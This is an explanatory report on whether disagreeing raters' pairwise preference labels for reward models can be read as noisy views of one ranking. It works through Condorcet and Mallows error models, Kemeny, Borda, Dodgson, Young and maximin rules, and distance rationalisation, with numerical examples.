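# Can pairwise preference labels from disagreeing raters be read as noisy views of one ranking?

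## Two explanations of why raters disagree

A pairwise label records one rater's judgment about which of two options is better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels, reasoning that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Raters often disagree, so anyone who wants to derive a single ranking from their labels has to assume, explicitly or implicitly, some explanation for the disagreement. The raters may all perceive the same true order, with some making mistakes, or they may hold different orders and report them accurately.

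### From labels to a reward model

The simplest pairwise label records which of two responses a rater prefers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers conversed with a language model and chose whichever of two candidate responses they found more helpful and honest. Many projects instead ask for a graded answer, from "A much better" to "B much better", though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often reduce the grades to a binary signal before training. Others derive pairs from rankings, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

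A reward model turns these labels into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. The training procedure scores both responses in a pair, converts the difference into a probability that a rater prefers the first, and adjusts the model so that the raters' actual choices become more probable. Developers then use the scores to train the language model itself. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use a reward model because it can score responses that no rater saw, but this also means that how its training handled the raters' disagreement affects every later response.

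Training data often doesn't show that raters disagreed. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts, usually with one labeler per pair so that the researchers could cover as many pairs as possible. On the pairs they shared, labelers agreed with one another 72 percent of the time. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't record this disagreement, so a choice that most other labelers would have rejected looks like any other label.

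Where several raters do see the same pair, developers tend to merge their answers. The largest recent sets of human preference data released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer line. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for a set of about 40,000 pairs, each marked by three to five raters on a scale from −3 to 3. The team keeps the three marks that agree most and discards the pair if those differ by more than two points. Otherwise it averages the three and rounds the result. The paper says a wide difference suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something. The finished dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the paper credits the filtering with part of that, so the figure is poor evidence that the raters agreed before filtering. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), filtering removed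 about half of all annotations, although that paper concedes that raters can differ because of individual preference and not only because they misunderstand the task.

The cause of disagreement is hard to study with existing data. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares different pools of raters, reports that few datasets keep each rater's separate label. PRISM, a well-known collection of conversations, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses the share of raters who preferred each response instead of a merged label, encountered the same shortage.

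### One split that fits both explanations

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response a to response b, and 40 prefer b. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting that explain this split differently. On the first view, some options are better than others regardless of who is voting, and votes are noisy estimates of which ones are better. All 100 raters were then judging against the same ranking, and if a really is better, 40 of them were wrong. This is the one-ranking assumption. On the second view, preferences are idiosyncratic, so there is no underlying ranking to estimate, and the purpose of voting is to find a compromise. The raters then disagree because they want different things, and all 100 labels are correct. This is usually called heterogeneous preferences.

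The same label frequencies can arise under either explanation. A label drawn at random favours a with probability 0.6 if every rater perceives a above b and reports it correctly with probability 0.6, or if 60 percent of the population prefer a and nobody errs. A mixture can give the same result. If 70 percent hold a above b and every rater misreports a quarter of the time, the probability is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. Taking the majority of three random labels does not separate these cases, because it favours a with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648 in all of them. Adding raters makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise but does not reveal its cause. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this limit for anonymous labels in general.

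How a developer should handle the split, however, depends heavily on its cause. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the classic argument for following the majority when there are two options: if each voter independently picks the better one with the same probability above one half, the majority's choice is the one most likely to be better. With enough raters, that choice is almost certainly right, and the minority labels are noise that averages out. If the raters' preferences differ, the majority shows only which option more of them prefer, and a reward model that scores a above b reflects the preference of 60 people over that of the other 40.

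Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, observe that standard practice treats pooled comparisons as observations of one shared preference and disagreement as random variation. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead interprets the probability that a label favours one response as the share of a population that prefers it, with each label a random draw from that population. Both interpretations lead to the same formula and the same trained model, so reward modelling does not require a choice between them.

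There is some evidence that individual raters make errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers and later judged some of the pairs again. They chose the same answer in 68.0 percent of 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. If each rater had a settled view, and each choice independently matched it with the same fixed probability, that probability would be about 80 percent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and some participants may simply have changed their minds. Still, it is hard to read these labels as error-free reports of fixed rankings. The result also doesn't show that the raters share a ranking, since two people with opposite views could each report their own with 80 percent reliability.

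Raters can also disagree without either making a mistake. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which one person dates to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They also asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three responses to each prompt and three participants judging them. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. The prompts were chosen because local backgrounds might affect the answers, so this proportion should not be generalized to everyday requests, and a person who accepts two responses may still prefer one. But when a rater has to choose between two acceptable answers, the resulting label looks the same as one that records a firm preference.

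*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that the error account does not suit questions of AI alignment, where people differ legitimately because their values or priorities differ. This argument seems more convincing for moral or political prompts than for coding questions. Some comparisons fit neither account well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that its queries lack "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the outputs are similar. The research team, who presumably understood the task in much the same way, agreed with one another on about 60 percent of four-way choices, against 25 percent for random guessing. If neither of two similar summaries is better, a rater who disagrees with the others about them has not made an error.

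### Rankings, cycles and winners

With three or more options, the majority preferences on separate pairs may not be consistent with any single ranking. A ranking lists the options from best to worst. A profile is the list of all raters' rankings of the same options, and it lets us count how many raters prefer each option in any pair. Datasets for reward models usually contain scattered pairwise comparisons from many people rather than a profile, but Ge and colleagues use full rankings because they make the theory easier to follow.

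Raters who are each perfectly consistent can still produce a majority cycle, in which the majority preferences run in a circle. For example, one rater may rank three items abc (a first, b second and c third), another bca, and another cab. Two of the three then prefer a to b (abc and cab), two prefer b to c (abc and bca), and two prefer c to a (bca and cab). Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, stress that models based on scores cannot represent such a pattern. The score of a would have to exceed that of b, which exceeds that of c, which exceeds that of a.

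Three raters who share one order can produce a cycle by chance if they sometimes err, so a cycle alone doesn't prove that raters have different preferences. But if their errors are independent and each rater is right more often than not on every pair, the majority on every pair converges to the true order as the number of raters grows, and cycles disappear. A cycle that persists among many raters is therefore strong evidence against that version of the one-ranking assumption. The absence of a cycle is much weaker evidence for it, because raters with different orders often produce no cycle.

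This report uses two ways of identifying a best option. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by majority in pairwise comparison. The cycle above has no Condorcet winner. An option's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The Borda count is usually done with points. A rater who ranks three options gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third. Dividing an option's total by the most it could have received gives the same score.

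Now suppose three of five raters rank the options abc and the other two rank them bca. The table gives the number of raters who prefer the row option to the column option.

| | over a | over b | over c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| b | 2 | – | 5 | 0.7 |
| c | 2 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

So a beats both b and c by 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner. But b has the highest Borda score, 0.7 (the average of 2/5 and 5/5), while a scores 0.6 (3/5 against each). No rater puts b last, and two put a last. The majorities form no cycle and fit the order abc exactly, whereas the Borda scores give bac.

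Either explanation can account for the disagreement among these five people. Perhaps a is best and two raters misjudged it badly, or perhaps those two have a reason for disliking a that the other three do not share. Whichever is true, a method that follows majorities will choose a, and one that follows average support will choose b. Fitted Bradley-Terry scores, which come from the formula most reward models use to turn score differences into probabilities, also favor b.

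### What recovering a consensus can mean

The claim that a single consensus can be recovered from such labels can mean three things, which differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is predicting the majority label on a given pair. For a and b in the example, the majority label is a, and a model can predict it without explaining why two raters dissented. A model can predict majority labels even when they form a cycle, as long as it predicts each pair separately and does not have to derive its answers from one score per option. High accuracy on this task does not mean that the raters are close to unanimous, since a 60 to 40 split and a 95 to 5 split have the same majority label.

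Recovering a whole order requires more. The majorities have to be consistent with one another, or someone has to choose a rule for the cases where they aren't, and the resulting order then depends partly on that rule. The rule can matter even when there is no cycle. In the example, majorities put a first, while Borda scores put b first. Recovering an order also doesn't mean that the raters will stop disagreeing. The order abc matches every majority among the five raters, but two of them hold a different order and may continue to hold it.

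The most ambitious meaning is recovering an order that is true independently of the raters, which is Conitzer and Sandholm's "absolute" quality. This requires the one-ranking assumption and a model of how raters err. Agreement with the majority can't confirm it. That would take a standard from outside the pool of raters, and such standards are hard to find for preferences over text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the majority label of three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77 percent of the time, against 72 percent for a single label. Averaging out errors would produce this improvement, but so would labelers holding different views if the researchers mostly held the more common one. The researchers also agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time on one subset of the comparisons, so they are more like another group of raters than an answer key.

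## Condorcet's error model and the Kemeny ranking

Recovering a true ranking from raters who disagree requires a model of their errors. The French mathematician Condorcet proposed the first one in 1785. He assumed that a true ranking exists, that each voter compares the options in pairs, and that every comparison is correct with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. Errors are independent across pairs and voters, so one mistake does not make another more likely. Under these assumptions, one can calculate which ranking best explains a set of votes.

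### The likeliest true ranking

Suppose the true ranking of three options is abc, and a rater compares each pair once, with each answer independently correct with probability p. A particular set of answers with d errors has probability p³⁻ᵈ(1 − p)ᵈ = p³φᵈ, where φ = (1 − p)/p. Each additional error multiplies the probability by φ, which is below 1 because p is above one half. At p = 0.6, φ is 2/3.

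The number d is the Kendall tau distance between the rater's ranking and the true one, which is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The distance between abc and bca is 2, because the pairs a, b and a, c are in opposite orders, while both rankings put b above c. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one ranking into the other (bca, bac, abc).

Independent comparisons can form a cycle, which is not a ranking. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes the usual repair, in which the rater discards cyclic answers and starts again. The probability of reporting a ranking at distance d from the truth is then φᵈ/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same whichever ranking is true. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. If abc is true and p is 0.7, a rater reports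 abc 43 percent of the time, bac and acb 19 percent each, bca and cab 8 percent each, and cba 3 percent.

The raters err independently, so the probability of a profile is the product of their separate probabilities. For n raters this is φᴰ/Zⁿ, where D is the sum of the raters' distances from the candidate true ranking. Only D depends on the candidate, and the probability falls as D grows. The maximum-likelihood ranking, which makes the observed votes most probable, is therefore the Kemeny ranking, the one with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the raters. It is the same for every p above one half, so we can find it without knowing exactly how reliable the raters are.

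Condorcet saw that when the pairwise majorities fit a single order, that order is the most likely one. But his instructions for breaking cycles give consistent results only for three options, according to Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*. Two centuries later, Young (1988) worked out the rule that Condorcet's assumptions imply, in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*.

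Three of the five raters rank the options abc, and two rank them bca. There are only six candidate rankings to check. The last two columns of the table give the probability that each candidate is the true ranking, assuming all six were equally likely beforehand.

| Candidate | Distance from each abc rater | Distance from each bca rater | Total | Probability at p = 0.55 | Probability at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
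| abc | 0 | 2 | 4 | 29.4% | 61.1% |
| bac | 1 | 1 | 5 | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| bca | 2 | 0 | 6 | 19.7% | 11.2% |
| acb | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10.8% | 0.9% |
| cab | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| cba | 3 | 1 | 11 | 7.2% | 0.2% |

Kemeny's rule returns abc because abc agrees with the majority on every pair, and any other order reverses at least one majority. At p = 0.7, abc is probably the true order. At p = 0.55, it is still the most likely of the six orders, but the probability that it is the true one is less than one third.

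### The likeliest best option

Young pointed out that the option at the top of the Kemeny ranking may not be the one most likely to be best, even if Condorcet's model is exactly right. The probability that an option is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first, and two moderately probable rankings can together outweigh a single more probable one. Elkind and Shah give the general formula in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*. For the five raters, the probability that a is best is proportional to φ⁴ + φ⁹ (from abc and acb), and the probability that b is best is proportional to φ⁵ + φ⁶ (from bac and bca).

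The two sums are equal when φ is about 0.682, or p about 0.594. Option a is more likely than b to be the best when p is above that value, and less likely when p is below it. At p = 0.55, the table's rows add up to a 44 percent chance that b is best and a 40 percent chance that a is best, even though the most likely ranking puts a first.

Option b gains when raters are unreliable because all six rankings then keep substantial probability. When φ is close to 1, φᴰ is roughly 1 − D(1 − φ), so an option is more likely to be best when the rankings that put it first have a smaller sum of distances. That sum is 13 for a, 11 for b and 21 for c. Each vote against an option raises its sum by two, so the smallest sum belongs to the Borda winner, the option with the fewest votes against it across all its comparisons. Young likewise notes in the abstract that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate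 of the best option than majority comparisons do.

Elkind and Shah say that Young's analysis of the best option "appears to be flawed", because his calculations seem to use a variant of the model in which the true relation can be a cycle. They still think the variant is worth studying. If answers differ in several respects, such as accuracy and tone, a could be better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. In the variant, the best option is one that truly beats every other, if there is one. For the five raters, a and b change places at the same value of p under both models.

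The gap between the likeliest ranking and the likeliest best option is not very worrying when there are many raters. Elkind and Shah note that repeating a profile k times moves the crossing point from φ to its kth root. With 100 raters in the same proportions, 60 for abc and 40 for bca, b is the likelier best option only if p is below about 0.505. More generally, *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) proves that when votes follow the Mallows model, the top of the Kemeny ranking and the likeliest best option almost certainly coincide once there are enough voters. If the true relation may be a cycle, the two can differ even with many voters. But most preference datasets have between one and five labels per pair, and with so few the gap can matter.

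### A median of opinions

The American mathematician John Kemeny proposed his ranking in 1959 without assuming a true order. Hannu Nurmi, who writes on voting methods, explains the idea as a search for consensus. If all voters submit the same ranking, that ranking is the collective one. If they don't, Kemeny's rule selects the ranking they could all reach with the fewest total changes to their stated preferences. This ranking is a median in the same way that the median of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

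The five raters could therefore agree on abc if the two who submitted bca each reversed two comparisons, for a total of four changes. This median argument works even if all five reported their own preferences perfectly, so using Kemeny's rule does not require assuming that the raters share one true ranking. The calculation is the same whether the result is meant as an estimate of a true ranking or as a compromise, so a developer who reports only a Kemeny ranking has not specified which is meant.

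The case for abc is weaker on the second reading, though. Choosing abc requires no changes from three raters and two from each of the other two. Choosing bac requires five changes in total, but only one from each rater, so someone looking for a fair compromise could reasonably prefer it. Minimizing the sum of squared distances, which penalizes large individual concessions, would also give bac, with a sum of 5 against 8 for abc. Under the error model, plain distances are added because independent probabilities multiply. If the raters simply want different things, that reason no longer applies, and choosing what to add up is a judgment about fairness. Other definitions of consensus and other distances lead to other voting rules.

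### Every scoring rule has its error model

Conitzer and Sandholm took common voting rules and asked whether each one is the maximum-likelihood estimator under some error model, whereas Condorcet started from an error model and derived a rule. *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) later showed that, within a very general class of rules, a rule has such an error model exactly when it is a balanced scoring rule. Under a scoring rule, each vote gives every possible outcome some number of points, and the outcome with the most points wins. "Balanced" is a technical condition that rules out a built-in advantage for particular outcomes.

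The proof takes the logarithm of an outcome's likelihood. The likelihood is a product over raters, so its logarithm is a sum over raters, and the terms of that sum can serve as points. Conversely, exponentiating the points gives probabilities. Kemeny's rule fits this pattern if the outcomes are whole rankings and each vote gives a ranking one point for every pair that the vote and the ranking order the same way.

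Borda's rule also fits, with single options as the outcomes. Pivato describes its error model, which Young found in 1986. Each rater compares the truly best option with every other option correctly with probability p, and is equally likely to put any other pair in either order. The model is odd because it assumes that a rater can recognize the best option but has no idea how to order the rest. Under this model, b is the most likely best option given the five raters' rankings at every p above one half, because b wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons and a wins 6. The same five rankings can therefore support a or b, depending on which error model one assumes.

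Some rules, such as taking the top of the Kemeny ranking as the best option, have no error model. Suppose 11 raters split into 5 with abc, 4 with bca and 2 with cab. Their Kemeny ranking is abc, so a wins. Another 16 raters split into 6 with acb, 5 with cba and 5 with bac. Their Kemeny ranking is acb, so a wins again. But if we pool the two groups, b beats a by 14 to 13 and beats c by 14 to 13, so b comes first.

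Suppose raters err independently given the best option. A maximum-likelihood estimate of the best option that picks a in both groups must then also pick a for all 27 raters, because the combined likelihood is the product of the two groups' likelihoods. Kemeny's rule can pick a different option because it estimates a whole ranking and takes the best option from the top of it, and the two groups returned different rankings.

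Pivato's theorem implies that being a maximum-likelihood estimator is a fairly weak reason to use a rule. Approval voting, where each voter marks any number of acceptable options, is also a maximum-likelihood estimator under some error model. Evidence that raters err in the way a rule's model assumes would be a better reason to use it.

### How many raters are enough

If Condorcet's model holds, recovering the true order takes surprisingly few votes. Caragiannis and colleagues study how many votes a rule needs to return the true ranking with a chosen probability. They prove that no rule needs fewer than Kemeny's with ties broken at random, and that the number grows only logarithmically with the number of options for every rule that returns the majority order whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent order.

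A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. In the Mallows model, a rater correctly orders two neighbors in the true ranking with probability p, and options further apart with higher probability. With n raters, the chance that the majority is wrong on a given pair is at most e raised to the power −2n(p − ½)², a standard bound for averages of independent votes. This bound falls exponentially with n, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of options. At p = 0.7, 86 raters are enough to get all 45 pairs among ten options right with probability at least 95 percent. For a hundred options, which have 4,950 pairs, 144 raters are enough. The number of raters needed depends far more on their reliability than on the number of options. At p = 0.55, even ten options need about 1,360 raters by this bound.

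Counting only first places is much worse. The number of votes it needs grows exponentially with the number of options, because the weakest options rarely come first. With ten options and p = 0.7, the option that is truly tenth comes first in about one ranking in 3,600, so comparing the weakest options by their first places takes thousands of votes.

These figures assume that each rater ranks everything. If each rater judges only some of the pairs, the same bound requires 86 labels for every pair, whereas HelpSteer3 collected three to five. Reward models partly make up for this shortage by learning from similar comparisons, but that depends on further assumptions about which comparisons are similar.

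Caragiannis and colleagues also loosen the error model, replacing the exact Mallows formula with the requirement that a ranking be less probable the further it is from the truth in Kendall tau distance. Rules based on pairwise majorities still find the true order as the number of votes goes to infinity, and so do rules based on the positions options occupy in the raters' rankings, including the Borda count. This gives a way to test the one-ranking assumption, because if it holds and errors meet this requirement, majorities and Borda scores must eventually agree as votes accumulate. They disagree in the five-rater example, but with five raters that could easily be chance. If 5,000 raters split in the same proportions, chance would no longer be a serious explanation, and the split would be strong evidence against the whole family of error models.

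### When some comparisons are harder than others

Condorcet's model uses a single p for every pair, which implies that raters are as likely to confuse the best option with the worst as with the second best. That is hard to believe. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also provides evidence against it, because repeated judgments were less consistent when the first preference was slight.

Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon let p rise with the distance between two options in the true ranking. The most likely ranking is then no longer the Kemeny ranking. Each vote that agrees with a candidate ranking is weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the value for the pair's distance in that ranking, so votes on options farther apart count for more.

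For the five raters, w₁ is the weight for neighbors and w₂ is the weight for options two places apart. If abc is the true ranking, the raters cast eight correct votes on neighboring pairs (three for a over b, five for b over c) and three on the distant pair, a over c, so the score is 8w₁ + 3w₂. If bac is true, they cast five correct votes on neighboring pairs and five on the distant pair, b over c, so the score is 5w₁ + 5w₂. bac therefore wins when w₂ is more than one and a half times w₁. For example, if raters are right 60 percent of the time about neighbors, bac wins if they are right 65 percent of the time about options two places apart.

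This makes sense given the mistakes each candidate ranking requires. If abc is true, two raters put the worst option above the best, and two swapped the neighbors a and b. If bac is true, three raters swapped a and b and two swapped a and c, so every mistake is between neighbors. Five small mistakes can be more believable than two large ones and two small ones.

The effect is large enough to overturn a Condorcet winner. In an example with nine voters and four options, the majorities give the order abcd, but the likeliest ranking is bacd if the voters are sufficiently unreliable. If option d, which loses to every other option, is removed and the error rates stay the same, the likeliest ranking of the remaining three is abc. The order of a and b therefore depends on a losing option. This is less strange when the goal is to recover a true order, because the votes on d are evidence about how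 far a and b stand from d, but it is hard to defend as a way of settling a dispute between people who prefer a and people who prefer b.

Their paper makes the error rate depend on how far apart two options are in rank, so three ranked options are always evenly spaced, even if two of them are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the options' scores instead.

### Raters who share a bias

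Even if p varies from pair to pair, the model still assumes independent errors, and it depends most on that assumption. Suppose the three raters who submitted abc all followed the same misleading guideline and would have made the same judgment whatever the options were like. In the extreme case, their three votes provide only as much information as one. Kemeny's rule, applied to one ranking abc and two rankings bca, returns bca, which has two disagreements with those votes against four for abc. The votes alone are not enough to tell whether this correction is needed.

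Larger samples do not correct a bias that some raters share. Suppose b is truly better than a, but some raters always choose a because it is longer, and the others choose correctly 80 percent of the time. If the biased raters are a fraction s of the pool, the expected share of votes for a is s + 0.2(1 − s), which exceeds one half when s is above 37.5 percent. Above that threshold, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 1 as more raters are added from the same pool. A biased minority can therefore produce a wrong majority, because the other raters' ordinary errors add to its votes for a.

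Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, drop the assumption that errors are random. They assume only that the raters' average distance from the true ranking is at most some number t, and ask how close to the truth a rule is guaranteed to get. A rule cannot always identify the true ranking. If half of the raters swap the top two options and the other half report the true order, both orders fit the votes equally well. The Kemeny ranking, however, is always within distance 2t of the truth. Its average distance from the votes is no greater than the true ranking's, which is at most t, so by the triangle inequality the two rankings are at most 2t apart.

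The bound does not shrink as raters are added, in contrast to the results for independent errors. If bca is the true order in the five-rater example, the average error is 1.2 and Kemeny's answer abc is off by 2, within the bound of 2.4. With 5,000 raters in the same proportions, it is still off by 2. This is a worst-case analysis, and raters do not coordinate to mislead. But a shared instruction or a shared taste for confident prose could push many errors in one direction, and the worst case would then be a more accurate description than Condorcet's model.

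Full rankings from a larger group can at least reveal that the Mallows model doesn't fit. Suppose 300 raters submit abc, 200 submit bca, and nobody submits any other ranking. If abc is the true order and p is 0.7, the model predicts about 93 raters each for bac and acb, and only 40 for bca. Changing p doesn't fix the mismatch, because bac, at distance 1 from abc, should always be more common than bca, at distance 2. Choosing another true order doesn't fix it either, because the true order should be the most common ranking, and the most common ranking here is abc.

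Such a result would refute the assumption that errors are independent with an equal p, but there might still be a true order. Perhaps abc is correct and 200 people share a bias against a, or bca is correct and the other 300 share a bias. Or the two groups may want different things. Kemeny's rule returns abc in all three cases.

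## Condorcet-consistent rules defined by the nearest consensus

As a median, the Kemeny ranking is the order on which the raters could all agree with the fewest changes to their own rankings. Voting theorists have generalised this idea as distance rationalisation. They choose which profiles count as a consensus and how to measure the distance between two profiles, then elect the winner of the consensus profile nearest to the actual votes. Disagreement is then a departure from some consensus, and each rule depends on an assumption about the kind of departure.

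Each rule combines a consensus class with a distance between profiles. A consensus class is a set of profiles that each have one undisputed winner. The distance between two profiles is zero only if they are identical, is the same in both directions, and is never more than the sum of their distances to any third profile. An option's score is the distance from the actual profile to the nearest profile in the class where that option wins. The rule elects the option with the lowest score.

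### What counts as agreement

The strictest consensus class is strong unanimity, where all raters submit the same ranking. A weaker class requires only that they all rank the same option first. The Condorcet class is weaker still and contains every profile with a Condorcet winner. Elkind and Slinko (2016), in *Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, show that measuring distance by the total number of swaps between adjacent options gives Kemeny's rule with strong unanimity, Borda's rule with agreement on first place, and Dodgson's rule with the Condorcet class.

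The five-rater example (three abc, two bca) shows that the winner can depend on the consensus class. Kemeny's rule puts a first, which takes four swaps. Borda's rule elects b because putting b first in every ranking takes three swaps, one for each abc rater, while putting a first takes four. Dodgson's rule elects a with no swaps because a is already the Condorcet winner.

Strong unanimity counts every dissenting label as a departure from agreement, while the Condorcet class includes profiles with a lot of dissent. Five raters who split 3 to 2 over whether a is the best or the worst option form a Condorcet "consensus", so a distance of zero doesn't imply that raters share a ranking. If three raters each choose one of the six orders of three options at random, 204 of the 216 possible profiles have a Condorcet winner, and the other 12 contain a cycle.

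Every rule built on the Condorcet class is Condorcet-consistent, because a profile with a Condorcet winner is at distance zero from itself and farther from every other profile. These rules can therefore differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, as in a majority cycle.

### Four ways to edit a profile

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2012), in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type*, compare rules that use the Condorcet class but count different edits. Dodgson's rule counts swaps of adjacent options. All raters stay in the pool, and any of them may have put two neighbors in the wrong order. Counting swaps suits raters who are competent but misjudge close calls. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules*, also connect the swap distance with models of voter error.

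Young's rule elects the option that can be made the Condorcet winner by leaving out the fewest raters. Young saw this as pattern recognition, where one looks for the largest part of the electorate that shows a clear pattern if the whole does not. Leaving raters out makes sense if a few misunderstood the task or answered carelessly and the rest are reliable. HelpSteer3 did something similar for each pair, keeping the three marks that agreed most. But if the raters left out had different preferences, the procedure ignores people who made no mistake.

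Maximin is usually defined as electing the option whose worst pairwise result is best. Elkind and colleagues prove that this is the same as electing the option that needs the fewest added raters to become the Condorcet winner. If an option is not yet the Condorcet winner and its lowest support against any rival is s out of n raters, it needs n − 2s + 1 new raters who all put it first. With k such raters, it has s + k votes against that rival's n − s, so k must be larger than n − 2s. Counting additions suits a pool that is too small or leaves some people out. The count is then the smallest number of missing supporters that would have made the option win.

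The fourth edit replaces a rater's entire ranking with any other. The Hamming distance between two profiles is the number of raters whose rankings differ. The resulting rule had no name, so the paper calls it the voter replacement rule. A rater who swapped two adjacent items counts the same as one who submitted the whole list upside down. That suits raters who are either reliable or useless, such as people who clicked at random. Hadjibeyli and Wilson also interpret the distance as the number of voters someone would have to bribe.

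Suppose four of nine raters rank the options abc, three rank them bca and two rank them cab. Then a beats b by 6 to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2 and c beats a by 5 to 4, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The table gives the size of the smallest change that would make each option the Condorcet winner.

| Option | Its one defeat | Swaps | Replacements | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
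| a | 4 to 5 against c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 3 to 6 against a | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| c | 2 to 7 against b | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

If one of the bca raters swaps the last two options, a gets its fifth vote against c and wins. Replacing that rater with one who puts a first also works. Deleting the rater only ties a and c at 4 to 4, so a second rater must be deleted. In general, a swap or a replacement can move a vote from one side to the other, which changes the margin by two, while a deletion or an addition changes it by one.

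All four rules elect a, and so does Kemeny's, whose ranking is abc with 10 disagreements. This agreement is weak support for a, because each option has only one defeat to overturn and every column of the table measures the size of that defeat. It also doesn't explain why the raters disagreed. If all nine reported their preferences perfectly, a would still win, even though five of them prefer c to a.

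### Replacing raters is not the same as deleting them

Replacement and deletion can lead to different winners, although they agree in the nine-rater profile, where each option needs exactly half as many replacements as deletions. In a 2008 catalogue of rules and their distances, Meskanen and Nurmi wrote that the Condorcet class with the Hamming distance gives Young's rule, a claim that implies the two edits always lead to the same winner. Elkind and colleagues show that it gives the voter replacement rule instead, and Hadjibeyli and Wilson also mark the catalogue's entry as incorrect.

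The counterexample has 29 raters and four options. Five raters put a first (two abcd, two acdb and one abdc). The other 24 split evenly among the rankings bcad, cdab and dbac. Option a loses to each of the other three 13 to 16. Option b beats a and c but loses to d 11 to 18.

Replacing three raters, one from each group of eight, with raters who put a first makes a the Condorcet winner. Of the three raters removed, two preferred b to a, two preferred c to a, and two preferred d to a, so a now wins every comparison by 15 to 14. Option b needs four replacements to overturn its defeat by d, so the voter replacement rule elects a.

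Deleting raters gives a very different result. Removing the eight cdab raters makes b the Condorcet winner, since b then leads d by 11 to 10. Each deletion from the groups of eight improves a's margin by one vote against two rivals but reduces it by one against the third, a net gain of one vote across the three. Option a must gain four votes against each rival, which takes 12 deletions, four from each group. Young's rule therefore elects b.

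The proof needs only those two kinds of edit, but the costs under the other two rules follow from the same rankings.

| Option | Swaps (Dodgson) | Deletions (Young) | Additions (maximin) | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| b | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| c | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| d | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Dodgson's and Young's rules elect b, while maximin and the voter replacement rule elect a. Option a loses narrowly to all three rivals, and b loses heavily to one. Adding a rater who puts a first helps it against all three rivals at once, but a swap helps it against only one. So the winner depends on whether the raters misjudged close pairs, some of them should not have counted, or the pool was missing people. The 29 rankings are not enough to tell which of these is true, so anyone who picks a rule is also choosing between a and b, even if they haven't considered the question.

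### A true distance for Young's rule

The number of deleted raters isn't a distance, because a distance must be the same in both directions. Deleting two raters can turn a group of nine into seven, but no deletion can reverse that. Counting added raters has the same problem, which Elkind and colleagues solve for maximin by allowing both additions and deletions and counting each as one edit. This doesn't change the winner, because adding a rater who puts an option first helps that option at least as much as deleting any rater does. For the same reason, the solution fails for Young's rule, which becomes maximin once additions count the same as deletions.

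A distance for Young's rule must be larger for any addition of raters than for every useful deletion. The paper first defines a step between two profiles when one contains all the raters of the other, with unchanged rankings, plus k more. If the larger profile has M raters, the step has length 2 − 1/(k + M² + 1). Deleting more raters makes the step slightly longer. Adding even one rater increases M, and because M is squared, this lengthens the step more than any useful deletion does. The distance between two profiles is the length of the shortest chain of steps between them, so no detour is shorter. Deleting some raters and adding others takes at least two steps, with a total length above 2, while a single step is always shorter than 2.

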